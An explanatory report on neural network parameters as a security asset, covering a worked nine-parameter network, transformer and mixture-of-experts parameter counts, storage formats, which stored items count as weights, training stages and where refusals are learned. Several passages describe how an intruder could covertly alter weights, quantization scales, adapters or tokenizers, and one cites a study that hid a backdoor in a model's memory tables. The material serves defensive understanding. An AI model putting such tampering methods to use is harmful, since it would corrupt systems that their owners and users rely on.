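# Neural network parameters as a security asset: what they are, which ones matter most, and why they are attacked

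## How a neural network computes with stored numbers

The parameters of a neural network are the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Engineers design the sequence of multiplications and additions that leads from input to output, but nearly all of the parameter values come from training, an automatic process that adjusts them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, equates a trained model with one particular setting of billions of these numbers.

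People who secure AI systems pay attention to a neural network's stored numbers because anyone who has them and knows the network's design can run the model, and anyone who can alter them can change what the model does. Both facts follow from the network's arithmetic, which takes only a few lines to write out for a small enough network.

### Units, connections and layers

A network consists of units, often called neurons. Each unit computes a single number and passes it along connections to other units. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. A large weight amplifies the number, a negative weight reverses its sign, and a weight of zero has the same effect as removing the connection.

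The receiving unit adds up the weighted signals and then adds another number, its bias. The bias is the same for every input, so it always raises or lowers the total by the same amount. The unit then applies an activation function to the total. This is a fixed, usually nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero, and its output is the unit's activation. Activations last only as long as the computation needs them, and each new input produces new ones, while the weights and biases stay the same.

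Units that work on the same signals at the same stage form a layer. The input layer holds the input, and the output layer produces the answer. Any layer in between is called a hidden layer because its values appear in neither the input nor the answer.

The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, attributes its popularity to simplicity and good results, and describes two older alternatives. The sigmoid maps any total to a value between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

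### A network with nine parameters

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and one output unit. Hidden unit 1 has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0. Hidden unit 2 has weights 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. Both use ReLU. The output unit has weights 2 and 3 and a bias of 0.5, and it applies no activation function, so the answer can be negative. For the input (1, 2) the computation runs as follows:

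- Hidden unit 1: 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 2 + 0 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0.
- Hidden unit 2: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves at 1.
- Output unit: 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

The hidden activations are (0, 1) and the answer is 3.5. The network has nine parameters: four weights into the hidden layer, two hidden biases, two weights into the output unit and one output bias. The inputs, activations and answer are not parameters, because they belong only to this run.

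Raising each parameter by 0.1 in turn, with the other eight left alone, gives a picture of what each one contributes for this input:

| Parameter | Value | Answer for (1, 2) after adding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1, weight on input 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Hidden unit 1, weight on input 2 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Hidden unit 1, bias | 0 | 3.5 |
| Hidden unit 2, weight on input 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Hidden unit 2, weight on input 2 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
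| Hidden unit 2, bias | −1 | 3.8 |
| Output weight on hidden unit 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Output weight on hidden unit 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Output bias | 0.5 | 3.6 |

Four of the nine changes don't affect the network's output. Hidden unit 1 has a total of −1.5, and a nudge of 0.1 leaves it well below zero, so ReLU still produces 0. Changing the output weight of 2 also has no effect, because that weight is multiplied by this 0. The output is most sensitive to hidden unit 2's weight on input 2, because a change to that weight is multiplied by an input of 2 and then by an output weight of 3.

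A larger change to one of the nine numbers can turn the positive answer negative. Replacing the output weight 3 with −3 makes the answer 2 × 0 + (−3) × 1 + 0.5 = −2.5, even though the design, the input and the other eight numbers are unchanged.

The parameters that are idle for (1, 2) can affect the answer for other inputs. For the input (4, 1), hidden unit 1 has a total of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, hidden unit 2 has a total of 3.5, and the answer is 13. Raising hidden unit 1's weight on input 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the answer for (4, 1) to 13.8 but leaves the answer for (1, 2) at 3.5. Someone who checked the network only on (1, 2) would miss the change.

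ReLU earns its place too. Without it, the two layers boil down to a single weighted sum, 4 times the first input minus 0.5 times the second, minus 2.5, and three numbers would do the work of nine. (For the input (1, 2) that sum gives 0.5.) ESIEE's *Neural Networks*, a course page from a French engineering school, shows the same collapse in general form: any stack of layers without activation functions between them is equivalent to one layer. The page then writes a two-layer network like this one in two lines:

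h = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)

z = hW₂ + b₂

Here x is the input, h the hidden activations and z the answer. W₁ is a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) holding the four hidden weights, and b₁ holds the two hidden biases. W₂ and b₂ hold the output weights and the output bias. The same two lines describe a network with thousands of units per layer; only the tables get bigger. The lines specify the network's design but not its nine parameter values, so someone who knows only the lines cannot work out the answer for (1, 2) or any other input.

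### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models use a design called the transformer. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A series of blocks then transforms the rows for the tokens in the text. Each block contains attention matrices, which bring in information from other tokens. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on each other token, the value matrix produces the information it draws, and the output matrix recombines the result. Each block also contains feed-forward matrices, which process every token separately. They form a much larger version of the nine-parameter network, with two layers of weights and an activation function between them. Normalisation steps keep the activations in a manageable range. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*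 (2022) describes a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the activations, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a stored scale and adds a stored offset. Of these values, only the scale and offset are parameters. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the numbers for a token into a probability for every possible next token. Some models save space by using the embedding table here too.

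Networks differ in which layers have biases. The small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for instance, has them in its feed-forward layer but not in its attention, embedding or unembedding.

The parts also differ greatly in size. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token with 768 numbers and has 12 identical blocks. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), its query, key and value weights together form a 768 by 2,304 matrix, and its feed-forward layer is four times as wide as its embeddings. *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) gives formulas for counting the parameters in a block. With d numbers per token, attention has 4d(d + 1) parameters, each of the two normalisation steps has 2d, and the whole block has 12d² + 13d. Each GPT-2 block therefore has 2,362,368 parameters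 in attention, 4,722,432 in the feed-forward layer and 3,072 in normalisation. The total is about 7.1 million per block and 85 million for all twelve.

In newer models the feed-forward share can be far larger. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that OpenAI published for download. Of the larger model's 116.83 billion parameters, 114.71 billion are in the feed-forward parts, 0.96 billion in attention, and 1.16 billion in the embedding and unembedding. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward sub-networks. This saves computation because only about 5.1 billion parameters are active for any one token.

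### Where the numbers sit

A file stores the parameters between runs. At 32 bits per number, the nine-parameter network takes up 36 bytes. The gpt-oss-120b file takes up 60.8 GiB. OpenAI quantized most of its weights, which means storing them with fewer bits, in this case 4.25 bits per parameter. Without quantization, the file would be several times larger.

One common file format is safetensors. According to the PyTorch project, which develops a software library for building neural networks, a safetensors file contains a short text header and raw blocks of numbers but nothing executable, so loading one cannot run an attacker's code. This protects the computer but does little to protect the model, since a file with −3 where the developer wrote 3 is still valid.

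To run the model, a computer has to move the numbers closer to the processor, for example by reading them from disk into main memory, the computer's working memory. Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once and have their own memory. According to the notes that accompany the Safetensors software, a GPU always needs its own copy of the data, even where an ordinary processor could use what is already in main memory. Hugging Face, a company that maintains a large public collection of models, gives code examples in its *Safetensors documentation* that fetch tables of parameters from the file by name and place them on a chosen device. When several GPUs share a model, a program can load only some of the tables. The quantized gpt-oss-120b, however, fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

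A model in use is therefore stored in several places: in a file on disk, in the memory of each GPU or group of GPUs that serves it, and perhaps in main memory. An attacker can read the numbers from any one of these copies, but changing the model's answers requires access to a working copy in GPU memory or to a file that someone will later load.

### Asset, confidentiality, integrity and availability

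In security, an asset is something whose loss or damage would hurt somebody who values it. The definitions of *asset* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover intangible things such as data, software and intellectual property as well as hardware. A weight file that a company spent a fortune to produce is an asset by any of these definitions. NIST has also begun to name parameters directly. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* lists model weights among the system components its guidelines will address. The project took that name in October 2026, after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in agency usage.

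Those guidelines aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the standard headings for what can go wrong with information. US federal law defines all of them in a single clause of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*:

- Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see the information. A model loses it when an employee copies the weight file to a private drive without permission.
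- Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. The nine-parameter network loses it when an intruder changes the output weight from 3 to −3.
- Availability means timely and reliable access. A chatbot loses it when an attacker floods the service with requests and customers get no replies, even though every parameter is still secret and correct.

The numbers have to be kept confidential wherever they are. One NIST definition of *confidentiality* covers data in storage, during processing and in transit. For a model, that means the file, the memory of the machines that run it, and the network links between them.

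Research on attacks against AI uses some of these words differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of such attacks, notes that researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where others in security say "confidentiality", and that they use the word for leaks of both a model's weights and its training data. Its term "integrity violation" is also broader than the legal definition, covering any deliberate interference that makes a system produce the outputs an attacker wants, including attacks that alter only the input.

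Suppose a system uses the small network and accepts any case that scores above 3. The input (1, 2) scores 3.5, so the system accepts it. Lowering the first input to 0.8 reduces the score to 2.9, so the system rejects the case. If an attacker made that change to get the case rejected, Vassilev and colleagues would count it as an integrity violation, even though all nine parameters are exactly what the developer intended. Parameter integrity is narrower and requires only that the values in use are the intended ones. It matters even when the parameters are public. OpenAI gave up the confidentiality of gpt-oss-120b's parameters by publishing them, but a hospital or bank that downloads the model still needs to know that its copy has the values OpenAI released.

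## What counts as a parameter and what does not

To keep a model's parameters secret, or to check that a copy has the right ones, you first have to decide which numbers count as parameters. This is easy for the nine-parameter network, but a large model comes with many other stored items, such as averages left over from training, lookup tables and caches. Published definitions differ on whether some of these count.

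### Four definitions

The broadest definition comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines a parameter as an "internal variable of a model that affects how it computes its outputs", as quoted in the *parameter* entry on Loterre, a French terminology portal. The standard also defines a model broadly, as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, a process or data. The slope of a line drawn through data points is therefore a parameter, and so is a constant that an engineer typed into a formula by hand. Read literally, the definition even includes activations, which are internal to the model, vary, and affect its output.

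The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, defines model weights instead. Its *Glossary* describes them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output, using wording from a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. The *Glossary* includes the weights of pre-trained models, fine-tuned models (which a developer has trained further for some purpose), and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

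*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most capable AI models, adds a condition about training. It defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that "is adjusted through training" and helps determine how inputs become outputs. The law uses the term only for frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The text is available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

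In its study of how developers can protect their models from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) describes weights as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model" and explicitly includes biases. This usage is broader than the one in Stanford HAI's glossary, where a weight is the strength of a connection between two units.

All four definitions cover an ordinary trained weight in a frontier model, but they differ on numbers that training never changed. An engineer could fill the hidden layer of the nine-parameter network with six random numbers, freeze them, and train only the output unit's two weights and bias. All nine numbers would affect the answer, so all nine would be parameters under the ISO/IEC definition and fit NTIA's wording. Only the three trained numbers would meet California's training condition or RAND's description of the parameters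 as learnable.

This difference could matter in a dispute. SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised changes to a frontier model's weights if someone dies or is injured as a result. If an intruder altered only frozen random numbers, the developer could argue that no "model weight" had been changed, even though the model's answers had.

### Three tests

Three questions help to separate parameters from the other things in and around a model:

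- Did training set its value?
- Is the value the same for every input?
- Does someone need it to run the model?

An item is a parameter in the sense that matters most for security if training set its value, the value is the same for every input, and the item is needed to run the model. Nobody can work out a trained value from the model's design, and producing it again requires another training run. If the value is the same for every input, stealing or altering it once is enough for all future inputs. An item that isn't needed to run the model matters less, because a thief can do without it and altering it does not change the model's answers.

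Hyperparameters fail the first test. Stanford HAI's *What is a Hyperparameter?* defines a hyperparameter as a value set before learning begins, either by hand or through a search procedure. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, also fails the third test because it has no role once training is over. The number of layers is also a hyperparameter, but it is part of the architecture and the model cannot run without it.

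The architecture is the same for every input and the model can't run without it, but people (or their search procedures) chose it, so it is not a parameter. RAND treats it separately from the weights partly because it is hard to keep secret. Many employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. RAND adds that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. The file for the nine-parameter network, for instance, would contain a two-by-two table, two biases, two more weights and a last bias. From those shapes, a thief could work out that the network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, but not that its activation function is ReLU. A thief who guessed that it had no activation function would get 0.5 for the input (1, 2) instead of 3.5.

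Activations are not parameters, because each input produces new ones. Anyone who has the parameters, the architecture and the input can recompute the activations, so an attacker does not need to steal them to run the model.

A mixture-of-experts model leaves some sub-networks idle for a given token, but the numbers in them still pass the second test, which concerns a number's value, not how often the model uses it.

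### Borderline cases

Many stored items pass some of the tests and fail others, or pass only with a qualification.

| Item | Did training set it? | Same for every input? | Needed to run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalisation averages (stored means and variances of a layer's signals) | Yes, as a by-product | Yes | Yes |
| Random weights that nobody trained | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quantization scales (multipliers that restore compressed weights) | Usually not | Yes | Yes, for the compressed copy |
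| LoRA adapter (a small trained add-on) | Yes | Yes | Only for the customised version |
| Router in a mixture of experts | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Engram memory tables (trained rows that the model looks up) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for full performance |
| Optimizer state (the training program's working notes) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cache of past activations in a chat | No | No | No, but it saves time |
| Tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens) | No | Yes | Yes |
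| Missing connection | No, if a designer left it out | Yes | Yes, as part of the design |

Batch normalisation, common in image models, rescales each unit's total using the mean and variance of that total. During training it calculates both from the current batch of examples and updates a running average of each. After training, the model uses the stored averages. PyTorch leaves these averages out when it lists a model's parameters, because the procedure that adjusts the weights does not change them. An intruder can still alter the model's output by changing them. Suppose hidden unit 2 of the small network had such a step, with a stored mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that it left the total of 1 for the input (1, 2) unchanged. Changing the stored mean to 2 would turn the total into −1, ReLU would replace that with 0, and the answer would drop from 3.5 to 0.5. Reading the averages is less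 useful to an intruder, since they reveal only rough statistics about the totals that the training data produced.

Frozen random weights are just as easy to sabotage as trained ones. A thief needs them too, because training fitted the later layers to those exact values. If a program generates them from a seed (a starting number for a random number generator), anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce them all.

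A compressed file stores each weight as a small whole number, and a quantization scale turns that code back into a usable value. With a scale of 0.5, for instance, a code of 6 stands for 3. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which groups of 128 expert weights share a scale. An intruder who doubles one scale doubles 128 weights. A thief who has the codes but not the scales knows how the weights compare within each group, but not how one group compares with another. Scales are often calculated from the finished weights. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, compresses a table of trained numbers without retraining and sets each scale to the root mean square, a kind of average size, of the numbers it will restore. On a strict reading of "adjusted through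 training", such scales are not model weights in California, although the compressed model is useless without them.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) customises a model without changing its original weights. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, and the new training adjusts only the numbers in the thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix and thin matrices 8 numbers wide, the adapter has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in the original matrix. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but the base model is often public, and then a thief who copies the small adapter file has everything a company added. An intruder can also swap the adapter, and checking the base model's file would not reveal the change.

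The router in a mixture of experts computes a score for every expert, and the experts with the highest scores process the token. The scores are activations, but the matrix that produces them normally consists of trained parameters. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 48 layers with 512 routed experts in each, picks 10 of them per token, and represents a token with 2,560 numbers. If each layer's router is a single matrix, as is usual, the routers have about 63 million parameters in total, far fewer than the 120.8 billion that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* counts in the experts. An attacker can read the routers to learn which experts handle which kinds of text, or change them to send tokens to unsuitable experts without altering the experts' own parameters.

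Routing can depend on values set during training or on a formula fixed in the architecture, as two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, show. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on one of them, describes a correction that the model adds to each expert's score when choosing experts, so that no expert is overloaded. After every training step, a simple rule updates the corrections according to each expert's load, with separate sets for text and images. Like batch-normalisation averages, these corrections are set during training but not by gradient descent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the first few layers of that earlier model instead use a predefined hash function, a fixed formula that picks the experts from the token's number in the vocabulary. Because this formula is part of the architecture, an intruder would have to change the program to alter the routing in those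 layers.

Optimizer state is produced during training but is not used to run the model. Adam, a widely used training method, stores two extra numbers for each parameter, which record how that parameter has been changing. A thief who steals these along with the parameters can continue training smoothly from where the developer stopped. Altering them does harm only if the developer resumes training.

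During a chat, the cache stores attention keys and values for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main part of the cache uses 890 bytes of GPU memory per token, or about 890 megabytes for a text of a million tokens, the longest it supports. The system also keeps some cached values on disk or in main memory to reuse for other requests that start with the same text. Activations can therefore outlast the computation that produced them, but they are still specific to a particular text. Someone who reads the cache may learn what a user wrote, and someone who changes it can alter the rest of that conversation and possibly others that reuse the same opening.

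A tokenizer gives every token a number, which identifies the token's row in the embedding table. Developers usually build the list of tokens from a large body of text before training the network. A thief who also has the tokenizer doesn't have to work out which row belongs to which token. An intruder can use the tokenizer to change answers without touching any parameter. If the intruder swaps the numbers for "yes" and "no", the network processes each word as if it were the other.

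A missing connection and a connection with a weight of zero produce the same output, but they differ for an attacker. The nine-parameter network has no direct connection from input 1 to the output unit, so an intruder has no weight there to change. In a ten-parameter version that includes this connection with a weight of 0, an intruder could raise the weight to 1 and change the output for (1, 2) from 3.5 to 4.5. If training or later pruning removed the connection, the list of remaining connections is itself a product of training, and a thief gains from reading it.

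### Engram and other memory tables

Some language models released in 2026 keep a large share of their parameters in lookup tables. Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced one such design, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). They reasoned that a transformer wastes several layers of computation recognising fixed expressions such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", which it could simply look up.

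For each token, an Engram layer works as follows:

1. It takes the current token together with the one or two before it, ignoring differences such as capital letters. Such a run of n tokens is called an n-gram.
2. Several hash functions turn each n-gram into row numbers, each for its own table. The same n-gram always leads to the same rows. Different n-grams sometimes share a row, but they rarely share a row in every table.
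3. The layer joins the rows it has found into one list of numbers, e. Two trained matrices turn this list into a key, W_K e, and a value, W_V e.
4. It compares the key with the current activations, h, to compute a gate between 0 and 1:

   gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

Here σ is the sigmoid, norm is a normalisation step, and d is the number of activations in h.
5. It multiplies the value by the gate, applies a small further transformation, and adds the result to the activations.

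The rows and the matrices pass all three tests, while the gate is an activation. Chen and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has two Engram layers. One of its rows serves the n-gram "a good". The row holds the same numbers in "key to a good holiday" and "there is a good and clear reason", but the strength of the gates, which they measure as the sum of their squares, is 57 times as high in the first phrase.

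Engram tables add little work per token because the model reads only a tiny part of them each time. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the two Engram layers each fetch 24 rows of 256 numbers per token, for a total of 12,288 numbers out of 196 billion.

A model still produces text without its tables, so the third test needs some evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in Engram tables, then switched off the tables' contribution. The model retained only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They acknowledge that some of the loss may be an artefact, because the rest of the network never had to work without the tables during training, but that would hardly explain why factual knowledge suffered so much more than reading comprehension. Chen and colleagues found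 a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Setting its tables to zero cut accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, from about 52% to under 16%, though the answers stayed well formed.

An attacker who reads the tables gets much of the model's factual knowledge, but can use it only with the rest of that model. Changing a row affects only the n-grams that lead to it, so ordinary testing can easily miss the change. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a memory without changing any other parameters.

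The tables may also be stored apart from the other parameters, in main memory. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can work them out early and fetch the rows in time. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a related design with a single memory layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that this was placed at the second layer so that the fetching can overlap with the first layer's computation. In the compressed copy of that model, the table accounts for 47.7 of 115.2 GiB and stays in main memory. A thief would therefore have to copy both main memory and the GPU's memory to get the whole model, and a defender would have to protect both.

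### Counting the parameters of GPT-2

The 12-block GPT-2, usually called GPT-2 small, has few of these complications. Its embedding table has a row for each of 50,257 tokens. A second table has a row of the same length for each of 1,024 positions in a text, so the model can distinguish the same word in different places. A final normalisation step after the 12 blocks has a scale and an offset for each of the 768 activations.

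| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 | 31.0% |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 | 0.6% |
| Twelve blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 | 68.4% |
| Last normalisation | 2 × 768 | 1,536 | 0.001% |
| Total | | 124,439,808 | 100% |

The feed-forward layers hold about 46% of the model's parameters, the token embeddings 31% and attention 23%. Biases and normalisation values number only 121,344, or about 0.1%, so including them in "weights" barely changes the total. An intruder could still do damage by changing them.

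The total depends on whether a table that is used twice is counted twice. GPT-2, like some other models, uses its token-embedding table again for unembedding, and counting the table once for each use would give 163,037,184 parameters. The lower total, which counts the table once, is the right one for security because there is only one set of values to steal or alter, and changing a row affects both how the model represents that token and how likely the model is to produce it.

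In newer models, the announced parameter count may leave out far more than biases. DeepSeek (2026) announced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a model with 552 billion parameters. According to the technical report, this figure covers only the backbone, the part of the model outside the memory. The memory, called Engram, consists of tables with another 196 billion parameters, or 26% of the full 748 billion. Chen and colleagues found that the tables take up 40% of the files. This share is larger because DeepSeek stores the tables at 8 bits per number and the rest of the model at an average of between 4 and 5 bits. A company that protected or checked only the announced 552 billion parameters would miss the memory, which holds much of the model's factual knowledge.

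## How training sets the parameter values

A program found the values of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 748 billion by gradient descent. Gradient descent is a loop that measures how wrong the network's answers are, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the answers less wrong.

Before the loop begins, the program usually fills the tables with small random numbers. Two hidden units that started with the same bias and the same incoming and outgoing weights would compute the same activation and receive the same adjustments, so they would stay identical. A developer can also start with weights from an older model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that began with the compatible part of its predecessor's weights and then trained on about 12 trillion tokens.

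Each pass through the loop has four steps:

1. Prediction: the network computes its answers for a batch of examples.
2. Loss: a formula compares the answers with the targets and gives a single number, which is higher for worse answers.
3. Gradient: for each parameter, the program calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The full list of these slopes is the gradient.
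4. Update: every parameter moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

The program then takes another batch and repeats the steps, often hundreds of thousands of times. The simplest update rule is:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The minus sign is there because a positive gradient means that raising the parameter would increase the loss, so the rule lowers it.

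### One step on the nine-parameter network

For the input (1, 2), the small network outputs 3.5. Suppose the target is 3, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01. The error is 0.5, so the loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

Backpropagation calculates the gradient by starting at the output and working backwards. With this loss, the slope at the answer is simply the error, 0.5. The rest follows by multiplication:

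- The output bias adds directly to the answer, so its gradient is also 0.5.
- The output weight on hidden unit 2 multiplies an activation of 1, so its gradient is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Hidden unit 2 reaches the answer through an output weight of 3, so the slope at its total is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. That is the gradient of its bias. Its two weights multiply inputs of 1 and 2, so their gradients are 1.5 and 3.
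- Hidden unit 1 is inactive for this input, so its weights, its bias and the output weight on it all have a gradient of 0.

| Parameter | Old value | Gradient | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1, both weights and bias | 0.5, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, −1, 0 |
| Hidden unit 2, weight on input 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.985 |
| Hidden unit 2, weight on input 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Hidden unit 2, bias | −1 | 1.5 | −1.015 |
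| Output weight on hidden unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Output weight on hidden unit 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.995 |
| Output bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

With the new values, hidden unit 2 has a total of 0.985 + 2 × 0.47 − 1.015 = 0.91. The answer is 2.995 × 0.91 + 0.495, or about 3.22, and the loss drops to about 0.024. A second step brings the answer to about 3.10.

The step has to be small because the gradient describes the slope only near the current values. With the same gradient, a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01 would move the answer past the target, to 0.745, and raise the loss to about 2.54.

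Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward run and one backward pass, because it reuses intermediate results such as the 1.5 above. Nudging the parameters one at a time, as in the table near the start of this report, would give the same slopes but need a separate run for each parameter. For GPT-2 small, that would be more than 124 million runs per update.

This example does not change hidden unit 1's parameters. The input (4, 1) does activate the unit, so an error on that input would change them. Under this rule, a unit that stays inactive for every training example would keep its starting weights and bias.

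### Why no one writes the values by hand

The update also changed an answer that it was not meant to change. For the input (4, 1), the network used to answer 13, and it now answers about 12.66, although that input played no part in the step. Each parameter contributes to the answers for many inputs, so a person who edits one value to correct one answer will usually disturb others. With nine parameters and a few targets, an engineer could still work out suitable values with algebra. For a language model there is nothing to work them out from, because no one has a formula for the right next word in an arbitrary text. Gradient descent needs only examples and a loss. (It also means that anyone who can slip examples into the training data has some influence over the values.)

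The values are also hard to interpret because different sets of values can produce the same answers. Doubling hidden unit 2's weights and bias to 2, 1 and −2, and halving the output weight on it from 3 to 1.5, changes four of the network's nine numbers but doesn't change its answer for any input. Swapping the two hidden units, along with all their connections, doesn't change any answers either. A 3 in a particular place in the file therefore has no meaning on its own. Researchers can learn what parts of a network do by experimenting on it while it runs, but they can't look up a fact in a weight file as they would in a database. An inspector can't recognise a wrong value by looking at it, either. A thief can still use a stolen model, because running it doesn't require understanding it.

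### The stages of a language model

During pretraining, a language model trains on stretches of text, and the target at each position is the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. No one has to label the text, so developers can train on trillions of tokens.

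Later stages continue from the values that pretraining produced. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents them for six open models. The largest, with 379 billion parameters, went through these stages:

- Pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing gave it most of its knowledge and general command of language.
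- Mid-training on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, with the same kind of loss, extended the length of text it could handle and shifted the mix towards reasoning, coding and instructions.
- Reinforcement learning let the model attempt tasks, scored the results with a checking program, and changed the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The team did this separately for five areas, such as search and scientific reasoning, and so ended up with five different sets of values. It then merged them into one.
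- Supervised fine-tuning trained the merged model on demonstrations of good answers, to fill the gaps that remained.

Some developers also average or combine whole sets of parameters, so not every final value comes directly from the update rule. In one case, merging five models took only a few minutes and kept most of what each had gained.

The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models and lists fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning for OLMo 2, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference tuning. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

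In preference tuning, the contrast between the two answers can matter more than the quality of the better one. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's average benchmark score started at 70.3. Further fine-tuning on the better answers alone lowered it to 64.5, while preference tuning on the same answers, paired with answers from a much weaker model, raised it to 72.9.

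### Knowledge, skills and refusals

The later stages take much less time than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining, including mid-training and the extension to longer texts, and about 9 days for everything after that. They also measured a sister model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, after each of the later stages:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
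|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (little-known people and works) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

The mathematics score rose sevenfold, while the two scores that depend most on factual knowledge barely changed. This fits the usual pattern, in which a model learns facts during pretraining and learns to use them in later stages.

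An experiment on activations inside the network supports the same conclusion. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the pretrained and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B pairs of true and false statements, such as two that place different cities in the same country. They copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one position and layer at a time, and mapped where this shifted the model's answer from "false" towards "true". The two versions' maps had correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. The method locates the activations that carry a fact, so it gives only indirect evidence about which parameters store it.

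Du and colleagues got a different result for refusals. They looked for a "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The pattern they found in the finished model also worked in the pretrained one, but the pretrained model's own pattern had little effect on refusals in the finished model, so later training had evidently created a new pattern.

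The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 appears to have learned to refuse harmful requests mainly during fine-tuning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to successive versions of the model and had another AI model judge whether each answer provided real help. On a test called SORRY-Bench, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. The rate fell to 3.0% after fine-tuning and was 3.9% for the final Instruct model. On a second test, AILuminate, the rates for the same three versions were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The pretrained model did not deliberately refuse the other 61% of SORRY-Bench requests. Rambling answers also counted as safe, so these figures probably understate the effect of fine-tuning.

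Reinforcement learning alone does not train a model to refuse unsafe requests. A version trained with reinforcement learning on general tasks, without fine-tuning first, gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, more than the pretrained model did. The effect of each training stage depends on its examples and scoring. Knowledge, skills and refusals are all stored in the same tables of numbers, and further training can change any of them.

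### How much training data the parameters can hold

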